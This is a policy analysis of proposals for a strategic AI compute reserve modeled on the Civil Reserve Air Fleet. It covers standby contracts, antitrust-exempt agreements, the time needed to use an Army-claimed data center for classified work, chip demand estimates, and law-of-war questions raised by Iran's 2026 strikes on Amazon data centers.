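Under a standby contract, the government and the company agree in peacetime on the price, timing and amount of computing, rather than settling them during a crisis as they would with a priority order or a seizure. Several recent proposals would apply this idea to AI chips, and most of them copy the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which President Truman created in 1951.

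### How the air fleet works

An airline joins the fleet by contract, pledging aircraft for long-range international, short-range international or domestic flights, and keeps using them commercially in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)* (2008), members had to commit at least 30% of their suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of their suitable cargo aircraft, with four complete crews for each aircraft.

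The government rewards members with peacetime business. Airlines in the fleet carry more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo on an ordinary day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). In fiscal year 2007, the contract guaranteed them $379 million, and the military expected to award another $2.1 billion.

The head of U.S. Transportation Command, which runs military transport, can activate the fleet with the defense secretary's approval. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major regional war, and Stage III for national mobilization. Under the terms in Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, an airline must have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours of receiving a mission, depending on the stage. Its own crews fly under civil aviation rules. The airline keeps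 operational control of its aircraft and can refuse a mission because of operational risk.

General Randall Reed, who heads Transportation Command, told the Senate in March 2026 that 29 airlines were under contract and that activation would add 253 aircraft to the military's long-distance airlift (Reed, 2026, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). He called 29 a record, but the Congressional Research Service counted 35 in 2008. The whole fleet, including short-range and domestic aircraft, had 441 aircraft in September 2024, about a third as many as in 2008. That was still enough for the military's plans, which required the equivalent of at least 256 wide-body aircraft.

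### Three activations in 75 years

The government activated the fleet for the first time on August 18, 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and kept it active until May 24, 1991. The highest stage it activated was Stage II. The airlines flew 5,460 missions, carrying 726,000 passengers and 230,000 tons of cargo, for $1.4 billion. Air Force officials estimated that buying military aircraft with similar capacity would have cost $15 billion to $50 billion.

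The second activation, for the invasion of Iraq, was smaller and lasted from February 8 to June 18, 2003. *DOD activates commercial airlift reserves* (Gilmore, 2003) reports that the Pentagon called up 47 passenger aircraft and left 31 cargo aircraft in reserve. By June 2, 11 airlines had flown 254,143 troops on more than 1,625 missions, according to *Reserve air fleet call-up ending* (U.S. Air Force, 2003). The military ended the activation once volunteer airlines could carry the remaining passengers under normal contracts.

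In 2021 the government used the fleet for the evacuation from Afghanistan. U.S. Transportation Command's *Afghanistan Evacuation Support* lists 18 aircraft from six airlines, on call from August 22 to September 12. They moved evacuees onward from safer places and did not fly into Kabul. According to Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*, these were all the aircraft committed under Stage I, and the command had begun talking to airlines on August 16, six days before the activation. Other airlines volunteered, and Air Force Times' *The Air Force evacuated 124,000 people from Afghanistan* (2021) counts more than 420 commercial flights by September 13, including theirs.

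Activating the fleet is a last resort. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Transportation Command gave the airlines a classified briefing and asked for volunteers. Five companies agreed, and five or six of their freighters landed in Poland on a typical day. The command used the same approach for Israel after October 2023. The program's manager, David Atkinson, said it tries to avoid activation because doing so harms the airlines' business.

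A compute reserve would probably work similarly. The Army would ask companies to volunteer and pay those that did. The companies would know that the Army could activate their contracts if too few volunteered.

### Ships and satellites

Shipping companies have a similar arrangement, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA). Reed says that VISA, when activated, provides nearly 20% of the capacity for moving dry cargo with deploying forces and over 95% of the ocean capacity for resupplying them. A separate agreement for tankers, which Congress renewed in 2022, covers 18 ships.

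Peacetime cargo alone does not keep enough American ships in international trade, because foreign-flagged ships are cheaper to run. The government also pays some owners yearly for each ship they keep under the U.S. flag and available to the military. A compute reserve might need similar payments if military business did not attract enough companies.

Satellites are a closer comparison to computing, because a company can transfer capacity without moving any equipment. *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies. Why not satellites?* (Albon, 2023) describes how the Space Force could hold satellite communications on retainer and use more in a crisis, without taking possession of the system. The Space Force has since set up a program for this, the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. But a data center normally has to decrypt data to compute on it, while a satellite company can carry an encrypted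 military signal without being able to read it. The Army therefore has to trust the data center's chips and the people who run them.

### Agreements between competitors

Each airline in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet signs its own contract with the government. A reserve can also require competitors to plan together. For instance, several cloud companies might agree on which of them would free up chips for the Army and which would take over the displaced customers. Antitrust law normally treats an agreement between competitors to divide up customers as a serious offense.

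The Defense Production Act allows such planning under 50 U.S.C. 4558. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials then work out a "voluntary agreement" with the companies. Before the agreement takes effect, the responsible official must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement expires after at most five years unless the government renews it.

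A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense if someone sues or prosecutes it under the antitrust laws. It must prove that it kept to the terms, and it loses the defense if it acted in order to violate those laws. It also has a defense against a customer's claim for breach of contract if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement in an emergency.

VISA is one of these agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up another for pandemic medical supplies in 2020. The section would remain in force even if most of the Act expired on December 11, so a compute reserve could still use it.

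### Proposals for a compute reserve

The United States has mobilized computing for an emergency once before, without standby contracts. In March 2020, the federal government, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free time on supercomputers and cloud systems. It grew to 43 members with a combined 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion calculations per second. The members reviewed over 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects, on subjects from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

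The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) credits the consortium's speed to systems that members already had and to a shared sense of urgency. The consortium had a working process within a week, but other scientific projects had to wait, and staff did the extra work on top of their usual jobs. Because the members had no formal agreements, the consortium could support only open research that its users would publish, which excluded most defense work.

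The council, which coordinates federal science policy, proposed a permanent reserve modeled partly on the air fleet. The government would pay for extra capacity at federally funded computing centers. The centers could use it for their own work in normal times, but in an emergency they would have to give up a much larger share of their systems. The council estimated that a reserve needs about 20% more capacity than its members use in normal times. On the example campus, that would mean another 30,000 chips, costing $900 million at $30,000 each, and another 60 MW of power.

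The plan for the National Strategic Computing Reserve has advanced slowly. On August 21, 2024, nearly three years after it appeared, federal officials tested it in a tabletop exercise with two hypothetical crises. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes the exercise as part of the reserve's development.

The 2026 proposals concern the wartime use of commercial AI data centers. QOSHE's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026) reproduces an op-ed from The Hill by Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major and fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Carroll fears that the military could run out of chips approved for classified work when it needs to retrain its models quickly. Buying enough in advance would leave expensive chips idle between crises. Carroll would instead let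 the military run classified work on commercial chips in defined emergencies, using software rather than separate buildings to keep the data apart.

In August, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank on technology and national security, published a proposal by Andreas Theodoropoulos for a Strategic Compute Reserve. The Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centers in peacetime, when the sites would also be secured and certified so that they could switch to classified work in a war. The case for the reserve rests on Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 U.S. campaign against Iran. During its first 38 days, military use of the Maven Smart System, which helps find and prioritize targets, rose to about 45 times its earlier daily volume and peaked at 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write).

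Even after that growth, the volume was modest for a large data center. Twenty billion tokens a day is about 230,000 a second. If one chip handles 200 tokens a second, a low assumption, the peak needed about 1,160 chips, close to what the Army's land rent might buy on the example campus. The argument for a reserve therefore depends on further growth. Another 45-fold increase would take more than 50,000 chips, a third of the campus. A war with China could also require large simulations and retraining.

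OpenAI favors dedicated government capacity over a right to call on commercial chips. Its chief global affairs officer urged congressional leaders in May to secure a supply of chips, data centers and operators under government control, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (Lehane 2026). OpenAI has an interest in this proposal because it could sell its models for use on the government's chips without giving up any of its own.

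| Proposal | Who would commit what | When the government could use it | Who would pay | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 consortium, 2020 | Members volunteered computing time and experts | During the pandemic | Members, largely from existing investments | It supported over 100 projects and led to the 2021 plan |
| National Strategic Computing Reserve, 2021 | Federal centers, universities and companies would commit part of their systems | When a crisis met criteria set in advance, or a federal oversight body approved | The government: $4 million a year for an office and software, plus 20% of agencies' computing investment | Tabletop exercise in 2024 |
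| Carroll's backup plan, April 2026 | Commercial data centers would run classified work | In predefined emergencies | The government, under contracts still to be designed | A proposal |
| OpenAI's strategic compute, May 2026 | The government would control its own supply | At any time | The government | The Pentagon has asked for money for its own data centers |
| Strategic Compute Reserve, August 2026 | Commercial data centers would agree to access in advance | In a war | Still to be negotiated | A proposal |

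The Pentagon's plans are closer to OpenAI's idea. DefenseScoop reports that its fiscal 2027 budget request includes hardened data centers at several sites, approved for highly classified work and filled with the Pentagon's own AI chips. The Special Competitive Studies Project puts the request for AI infrastructure at nearly $30 billion. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would establish a "Civil Reserve Industrial Base". The name is similar to the air fleet's, but the provision appears under logistics and sustainment, so it is probably meant for manufacturing and repair.

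The length of the war determines whether owning chips or reserving them is cheaper. Buying 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, and renting them would cost $2.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Renting is cheaper for the first 625 days, and for longer once the cost of a building and power is included. The government would also have to replace its own chips every few years, even if no war came. Owning makes more sense for work the military does every day.

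### Whether computing is enough like air transport

The proposals assume that standby contracts would work for chips as they do for airliners. That depends first on whether there is spare capacity. AI companies have consistently said they want more chips than manufacturers can supply, according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank, so an activation would almost always interrupt someone's work. Keeping even 7% of the example campus's chips (10,500) idle would cost about $184 million a year in lost rental income.

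The air fleet does not depend on idle aircraft, because airlines fly the committed planes commercially between activations. Those planes make up less than 7% of the airlines' 7,000 or so aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *Increase In CRAF Planes Would Bolster USAF Airlift For Pacific, Paper Says*. A tenant could likewise commit 10,500 chips and use them until the Army called them up. The supply of chips is also growing fast, while airlines struggle to replace old freighters. The chip shortage makes a reserve more expensive but does not rule one out. A more serious worry, which one company raised when the government asked for comments on the 2021 plan, is that the crisis itself could disable the reserve's computers. Unlike aircraft, a data center can't be moved away from danger.

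The second assumption is that one unit can replace another. Airliners are only partly interchangeable, since they cannot carry the largest military equipment and freighters need strong floors and tie-downs for pallets. Chips of the same type are more uniform, so a model that runs on one company's chips will usually run on the same chips elsewhere, and the Army could send the model there over a fiber line.

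Classified work is harder to move. The cloud company CoreWeave is working with the defense contractor Leidos to sell computing to spy agencies and the Pentagon. The Next Web (2026) describes the product as CoreWeave's commercial system rebuilt to the rules for classified work. Commercial chips are of little use for secret data without that preparation and the security approval that follows. Training a large model also requires thousands of chips on one fast network, so 500 chips at each of 20 sites would not easily replace 10,000 in one place. The analogy therefore works well for running an existing model on many chips, but much less well for the rapid retraining that Carroll has in mind.

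Activation would change the work of data center staff less than it changes the work of airline crews. When the military activates the air fleet, pilots fly military passengers to unfamiliar airfields. On the example campus, the 100 or so employees would maintain the same cooling and power systems in the same building. The tenant's engineers could keep the chips running while the Army submitted jobs, much as an airline lets the military assign missions.

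The hard part of a standby contract would be agreeing on what the Army could run. An airline can refuse a flight because it is too dangerous, and an AI company might want a similar right to refuse a use it considers wrong. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 showed how hard it could be to agree on such a right. Negotiating the contract would at least expose the disagreement in peacetime, when the Army could still find another supplier. The disagreement would also be easier to avoid if the Army brought its own model and rented only the chips. The company would then be closer to an airline carrying sealed cargo, although it might still object to how the cargo would be used.

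It is less clear that peacetime business would be a sufficient reward. Airlines accept the risk of activation partly because it is rare. The three activations in 75 years lasted about 14 months in total. At the same rate, a tenant would lose its committed chips for an average of about six days a year, and the government would pay for those days. The Pentagon also has business to offer. DefenseScoop reports that it has signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks.

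However, the military is a small customer for the AI industry. The nearly $30 billion request is about 4% of the almost $700 billion that five large technology companies plan to invest in 2026, and part of the request would go to the Pentagon's own buildings. The reward also works only if companies outside the reserve lose business. The military can tell a reluctant airline that others will fly its troops, but it would hurt itself by refusing to buy the best available AI model because the developer had not joined. The incentive should therefore work better on cloud companies, which rent out similar chips, than on developers with a model the Pentagon particularly wants. To attract such a developer, the government might have to pay a retainer, as it does for ships.

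The last assumption, that commercial customers can wait, is true of only some of them. A company training a model saves its progress regularly, so unlike an airline in mid-flight, it can stop and resume later. Work such as generating test data can often run a week late. But a hospital or bank that uses a model all day cannot wait, and a developer that loses three months of training time may fall behind a rival whose chips the government did not call on.

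Experience with the air fleet suggests that the size of the call-up matters most. The Department of Defense (2021) expected its call-up of 18 aircraft to have no major impact on commercial flights, because they were about a quarter of 1% of the airlines' total. The same share of the example campus is fewer than 400 chips. At 30%, the share that the older rules required for passenger aircraft, the tenant would lose 45,000 chips and could not protect all its customers. Spreading the burden over many companies would help, and a voluntary agreement would let them plan how to share it.

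### A standby commitment in a base lease

An Army lease could include a standby commitment, because section 2667 lets the Secretary add such terms. The simplest version would require the developer to supply, say, 15,000 chips within 72 hours of activation. That would fail on the example campus, because the tenant owns the chips.

The lease could instead require the developer to rent its halls only to companies that have signed a standby contract with the Pentagon. The contract would set the number of chips, the notice period, the price and the permitted uses, and the parties could renew it every few years as the chips changed. The lease would run for its full 25 or 50 years, and any later tenant would also have to sign a standby contract. Because the Pentagon would pay under the standby contract, the $500,000 limit on leases would not apply. At $2 per chip-hour, 15,000 chips would cost about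 $65 million for 90 days.

Banks should find a standby commitment easier to accept than a right to revoke the lease, because the tenant stays, the rent continues and the Army pays for what it uses. However, the developer would have fewer possible tenants, and those willing to sign might want lower rent. A 4% discount on the tenant's $500 million annual rent would cost the developer $20 million a year, as much as the ground rent at $20,000 per acre. If the developer recovered that cost through lower ground rent, the Army could end up providing the land for free in exchange for the commitment.

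The Army also has limited leverage at the two sites furthest along, because it chose Carlyle and CyrusOne for exclusive negotiations and has no second bidder at hand if either refuses to commit computing. It has more leverage at the nine bases in its November offer, where bidding is still open. If it amended the offer before bidding closed, companies could compete partly on how much computing they would commit.

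A compute reserve does not require federal land. The Pentagon could sign the same contract with the tenant for all its data centers, on public or private land, and let the company choose which chips to supply. The reserve would then survive the loss of any one site, and the Army would not have to bargain separately with every developer. A lease is more useful for securing building features that are expensive to add later, such as a hall that can be closed off for classified work, a protected line to the base and 14 days of backup power.

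## What could be put to use, and how quickly

If one of these claims succeeds, the Army might have the right to use 50,000 of the example campus's 150,000 chips for 90 days. On the first day, the chips would be running the tenant's software in a building that nobody has approved for classified work, and the staff would have no clearances. The Army could have the chips switched off within hours and could start some unclassified work within days. Classified work might not start before the 90 days were over, unless someone had prepared part of the building in peacetime.

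### Freeing the chips and loading a model

The tenant's engineers would first have to stop or move whatever is running. They could stop a training run in minutes, but customers who cannot wait would need room in another data center, and arranging that could take days or be impossible.

At 72 chips to a rack, 50,000 chips fill about 700 racks. The drives in those racks hold the tenant's models and its customers' files, and the tenant would want to copy out anything it needed before erasing them. If the drives are encrypted, deleting the keys makes them unreadable in seconds. Overwriting a large drive can take hours, though staff can do many at once. Returning the racks could be harder, because the Army would probably keep or destroy any drive that had held secret data.

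The government then needs a model to run on the chips, and copying one is quick. A model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in roughly ten minutes. Getting the right to use the model can take much longer. The eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks include developers of open models, according to remarks by Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. But an agreement for one network does not necessarily let the Army run the model in a commercial building.

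The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to change models on classified systems. By September 10, just over six months after it excluded the company, the department had moved about 90% of the classified work to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, who expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on the Maven targeting system had moved months earlier. The seven months cover many systems that were already in use, so a single new installation should go faster. But the replacement models presumably went onto systems that already had security approval, which the campus lacks.

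Michael also said he was alarmed that software might fail or refuse a task in the middle of a fight (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). The Army would avoid part of that risk if it brought a model whose weights it held and had permanent rights to use. It would still depend on the people who keep the hardware running. If 5% of the 50,000 chips failed in a year, someone would have to repair or replace about seven a day. The chip manufacturer and the cooling supplier would have to keep sending parts and software updates, and only the tenant's engineers know how the network fits together.

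### Approval for secret work

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by impact level, a scale of data sensitivity that it kept in the January 2025 version of its cloud security guide (DoD, 2025). Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, so even some unclassified military work needs approval first. Level 6 covers data up to Secret.

Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* sets out the main requirements for providers at that level. The provider must have a contract with the Pentagon or another federal agency and use dedicated equipment in a facility approved for classified work. The system may connect only to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret data. Government users can share the equipment if software keeps them apart, but the provider must physically separate them from commercial customers. US citizenship rules also restrict which of its staff can access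 the data.

On the example campus, the Army's 50,000 chips share a network with the tenant's other 100,000. Engineers would have to cut those connections, give the Army's chips their own storage and management computers, and close off the halls. Carroll's proposal to use software to keep classified work separate would require changing the physical separation rule.

The Pentagon does not appear to publish a typical time for this approval. Stanley listed authorizations to operate and connect systems among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" he wanted to clear, which suggests they cause real delays. Even CoreWeave left the accreditation and secure architecture of its classified cloud to Leidos. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) identifies clearance, rather than chips, as the constraint.

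The hardware could also be a problem. In June 2026 the Army warned against two proposals in Congress to limit Chinese-made equipment in defense-related data centers, because American industry does not yet make some of the components (Bloomberg Government, *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push*). If such a limit became law and applied to a site taken over in wartime, the Army would be very unlikely to replace the restricted parts within 90 days.

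Staff clearances are the only step with good published times. ClearanceJobs reports that the latest averages for defense contractors are 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret. At that average, a technician who applied on the first day of the Army's claim would get a Secret clearance more than three months after the claim ended.

*AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's claim that AI is speeding up the checks. But the investigation accounts for only 59 of the 197 days, and the decision that follows it for 117. Even if AI cut the investigation time to zero, the remaining steps would take 138 days at the current pace. Automating decisions in simple cases could shorten that time, but a surge of wartime applications would lengthen it. The agency's caseload already grew from 101,000 to 121,000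 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

People can sometimes start work after a preliminary determination, which the council says takes 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 for high-risk ones. Those figures combine federal employees and contractors. A contractor's interim clearance is a separate procedure with no published time, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers. The Army could move fastest by borrowing people who already have clearances, either from its own ranks or from a cloud company that does classified work. They would not know the campus, so its uncleared employees might have to work beside them under escort.

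The estimates in the last column below are rough. They assume a cooperative tenant and no preparation.

| Step | Published time | Estimate for the campus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop or move the tenant's work | None found | Minutes to hours for training, days or longer for customers |
| Erase or isolate data | None found | Hours to days |
| Load a model | About seven months to change models across classified systems | Hours, if the Army already has the rights |
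| Connect to SIPRNet | None found | Weeks if a suitable line exists, months if not |
| Approve the site for Secret work | None found | Months |
| Clear staff | 197 days for Secret, 243 for Top Secret | Days to weeks with borrowed staff, otherwise months |
| Keep operator and vendor support | Not applicable | Needed from the first day |

If a hall already met the Level 6 rules and had a line to the base and a cleared crew, most of the steps that take months in this table would take days. Level 6 only covers information up to Secret, so Top Secret work would need a further approval.

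### Denying, running and training

Denying the chips to others is the fastest use. The operator can cut the power, or technicians can disconnect the site from outside networks, and neither step requires a security clearance. The government might want this if a hostile state's front company were renting the chips, or if the tenant were training a model that officials considered dangerous. But someone can copy a model off the site in about ten minutes, so the Army would have to cut the lines before anyone had reason to copy it. Even then, the tenant might have copies elsewhere.

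The Army could also begin unclassified work within hours on any model the tenant already sells access to. It would send requests as other customers do, and the tenant would give the Army's requests priority. Loading the Army's own model would take days. Work with sensitive but unclassified data could start that soon only if the tenant's service already had approval at Level 4 or 5. Secret work would have to wait for most of the steps above.

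Training covers two different jobs. The smaller one is adjusting an existing model with new data, for instance after an enemy changes its radar signals or camouflage. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports about 1,048 trillion operations a second per chip on Nvidia's GB200 when training a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At that speed, and using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, 1,000 chips could train the model on 100 billion new tokens in about six hours. Collecting the data and testing the result would take far longer.

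Training a new frontier model would take much more computation. If it took 10<sup>27</sup> operations, an assumed figure, 50,000 chips would need about 221 days at the same speed, and the training would be about 40% done when the Army's 90 days ended. All 150,000 chips would need 74 days. Training would probably take longer than this, because the speed was measured on far smaller groups of chips and large runs lose time to failures and communication between chips. The Army would also need a team that knows how to train such a model, and most of those people work for the AI companies.

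If the data is unclassified, the tenant could train a model on the campus as it stands, without a secret network, and the Army could copy the finished model to approved chips elsewhere. This could be the most useful military work an unprepared campus can do in the first weeks.

### How many chips a war would need

The Special Competitive Studies Project argues for a compute reserve by citing a figure of 20 billion tokens a day. That figure comes from a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), and it is a peak that Maven reached "at one point" in the war with Iran, not a daily average. The spokesperson said peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, so the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens.

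Two other official figures are much lower, but they count different things. Stanley said in May that agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a task over several steps, used 894 million tokens a day. In a court filing, he said the Pentagon's top-secret network used nearly two billion tokens a day, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026). A site with only Level 6 approval could not handle any of that top-secret traffic.

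If each chip handled 1,000 tokens a second, about 230 chips, or 0.15% of the campus, could meet the peak rate of about 231,000 tokens a second. Measured speeds vary widely. Wccftech reports 226 tokens a second per chip for Nvidia's GB300 with very long inputs. The Decoder reports that 288 GB300s together handled about 2.49 million tokens a second, or 8,600 each, in the industry benchmark MLPerf. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives speeds between these two for DeepSeek's models on the older H800 chip.

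| Conditions | Tokens per second per chip | Chips for the peak day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GB300, very long inputs | 226 | About 1,020 |
| Assumed round figure | 1,000 | About 230 |
| H800, writing output | 1,850 | About 125 |
| H800, reading new input | 4,026 | About 58 |
| GB300, benchmark test | 8,600 | About 27 |

Analysts probably feed Maven far more text than they get back. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input, about 64 of the older H800 chips could have handled the peak day. But all the measured speeds are for DeepSeek's models, and a model that uses more parameters per token would be slower. Demand is also uneven. If the busiest hour carried five times the average load, the military would need about 1,160 chips at 1,000 tokens a second, or 5,100 (still only 3% of the campus) at the slowest speed in the table.

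Stanley still calls compute a bottleneck, most likely because, as Constantin suggests, the military is short of chips on approved networks. An unprepared campus would probably do little to relieve that shortage. Token counts also leave out much of the military's computing, such as simulations, training and the analysis of drone video by older kinds of AI.

A war with China could need far more compute. The Special Competitive Studies Project argues that it would exceed anything the Pentagon currently plans for. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general quoted by Ma, expects future wars to produce enormous amounts of intelligence, cyber, logistics and targeting data, and wants enough capacity "to train AI on all of it". Neither estimates how many chips this would require. Another 45-fold rise in Maven's use, at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, would require about 10,400 chips.

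AI agents could push demand much higher, because they can work around the clock without waiting for a person to type. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the whole campus could process 13 trillion tokens a day, about 650 times the Iran peak. A million agents would use all of that capacity if each averaged 150 tokens a second.

The military is not close to this yet. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the military's GenAI.mil portal added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini only on August 31. In September an official complained to Vincent that the portal did not let users build agents, and that 20 minutes' work with a commercial model at home would take four hours on government systems. Current use therefore probably understates what the military would want once its tools improved. The complaint also suggests that extra chips would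 help less than better software, at least at first.

The government could also start with existing classified clouds instead of the campus. Microsoft runs a Secret-level cloud with cleared staff from three regions more than 500 miles apart. Amazon launched another in June 2026 for companies doing classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). The number of AI chips in these clouds is not public, but the government could use any spare ones for secret work much sooner than it could use the tenant's chips.

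### The same campus on private land

If the developer had built an identical campus on private land five miles from the base, the tenant would still own the chips, the staff would still lack clearances, and the halls would still need the same approval for secret work. The model licenses would also be the same.

The most visible difference between a data center on a military base and one on private land is the fence. Edwards Air Force Base advertises the security of "military-patrolled federal property" to developers, but a data center with its own entrance would sit outside the base's security. Patrols would make a data center inside the fence harder to break into, but they would not replace locked halls, staff with security clearances or an isolated network.

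A secure line to the base would be easier to lay across government land, because the Army would not need permission from private landowners. That could save months if no suitable fiber existed, but almost no time if a telecom carrier had spare fiber the Army could lease. Distance would add little delay, since light covers five miles of fiber in about 40 microseconds. A site on a base can also be close to civilian neighbors. One of the parcels the Army considered at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, according to Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*.

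The Army's lease could require a private developer to install backup generators it might not otherwise buy. But if the developer installed the same generators at a private campus five miles away, the base would have no first call on the electricity, and the campus might keep more of its chips running in a power outage than a data center on Army land would.

The base's existing secure rooms could be more valuable. Analysts could work in them while the chips stayed in the developer's building, though the chips would still need approval. For smaller jobs, the Army could buy or requisition a few racks and install them in an already approved room. The average load on the peak day of the Iran war would fit in four racks at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, or 15 at the slowest measured speed. Including cooling, four racks need about 580 kilowatts and 15 need about 2.2 megawatts, which is probably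 more power than many older rooms could supply. Where a room could supply enough, the Army would not have to clear the campus's staff or approve its halls, and trucks could bring the racks from a site on private land almost as easily as from the campus.

The Pentagon already depends on data centers outside its bases. xAI, which makes Grok, has data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. When a lawsuit threatened the power plant that supplies them, Stanley told the court that a shutdown would reduce xAI's capacity to train future versions of Grok and impair the department's ability to meet its national security mission. Terrill reports that, by Stanley's account, the military had used Grok to help deploy more than 2,000 munitions in the first four days of the war with Iran. A finished model can be moved from these data centers to a classified network, so its usefulness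 to the military does not depend on who owns the land where it was trained.

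## When a government claim makes a data center a lawful target

Once the Army has a claim on the example campus, an enemy may want to destroy the campus before the Army can use it. Under the law of war, the enemy may attack it only if it is a military objective, which depends mainly on what the chips are doing or will soon do. Most of the government's legal rights over the site would therefore not make it a lawful target, but military work could, even if it used only a small share of the chips.

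### How the law defines a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for treating an object as a lawful target. The object's "nature, location, purpose or use" must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian, and an enemy may not target it.

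The United States, Iran and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. But states accept the definition as customary law, which binds all three, according to *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a Just Security primer by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt. A commercial data center cannot qualify by nature, as military aircraft do. A bridge may qualify by location if it lies on an army's supply route. "Use" means what an object does now, and "purpose" means its intended future use.

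Purpose matters most when the government has not yet exercised its claim. An attacker does not have to wait until the first military job runs, but according to the primer, it needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object militarily. Worst-case assumptions and "mere capacity for conversion to military use" are not enough.

*Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just Security article by Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska, quotes two official texts that support a demanding standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the Protocol rules out attacks that offer only potential or indeterminate advantages, and requires commanders to have enough information to judge the advantage. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, commanders are to presume that an object is protected unless the available information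 indicates that it is a military objective. Neither passage gives a probability, so two honest commanders could reach different conclusions from the same intelligence.

Under the Pentagon's manual, more things count as a contribution, including objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining capability", such as oil exports that pay for the war. Most states and commentators reject this view because nearly every productive business in a country at war helps to pay for the war. An enemy could use the American view to justify attacking the example campus, by arguing that the tenant's foreign sales finance the war. The argument would be weak under the law that most states accept, but the United States would find it hard to object to.

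### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026). The Intercept (2026) calls these the first deliberate attacks on private data centers in military history.

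The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that the strikes impaired two of Amazon's three "availability zones" in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Cloud companies divide a region into these zones so that one can take over if another fails, but this works less well when two fail at once. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps.

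Repairs have gone badly. At the end of April, Amazon still listed 31 services in the UAE and Bahrain as disrupted (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In September, the company said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then, most customers had restarted in other regions using backups or data they could still copy.

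Iran has given different reasons for striking data centers. In March, state television said the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iran also argued that the US military ran intelligence analysis and war simulations there, according to O'Grady's *In the Line of Fire* (2026). On April 2 the Guards said they had destroyed an Amazon center in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations, and called the companies they were targeting "espionage" firms (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). In July they claimed a cruise missile strike on Amazon in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes at an Iranian nuclear power plant, according to Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). The New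 York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* reports that satellite images support the July claim.

Of these reasons, only military use could make the data centers military objectives. Even then, Iran had to establish that use before attacking and could not attack to find out whether it existed. Retaliation does not justify attacking a civilian object, except possibly as a formal reprisal, which requires a prior warning and the failure of other remedies. A state may take reprisals only against the state that broke the law, so American conduct could not justify one against Bahrain.

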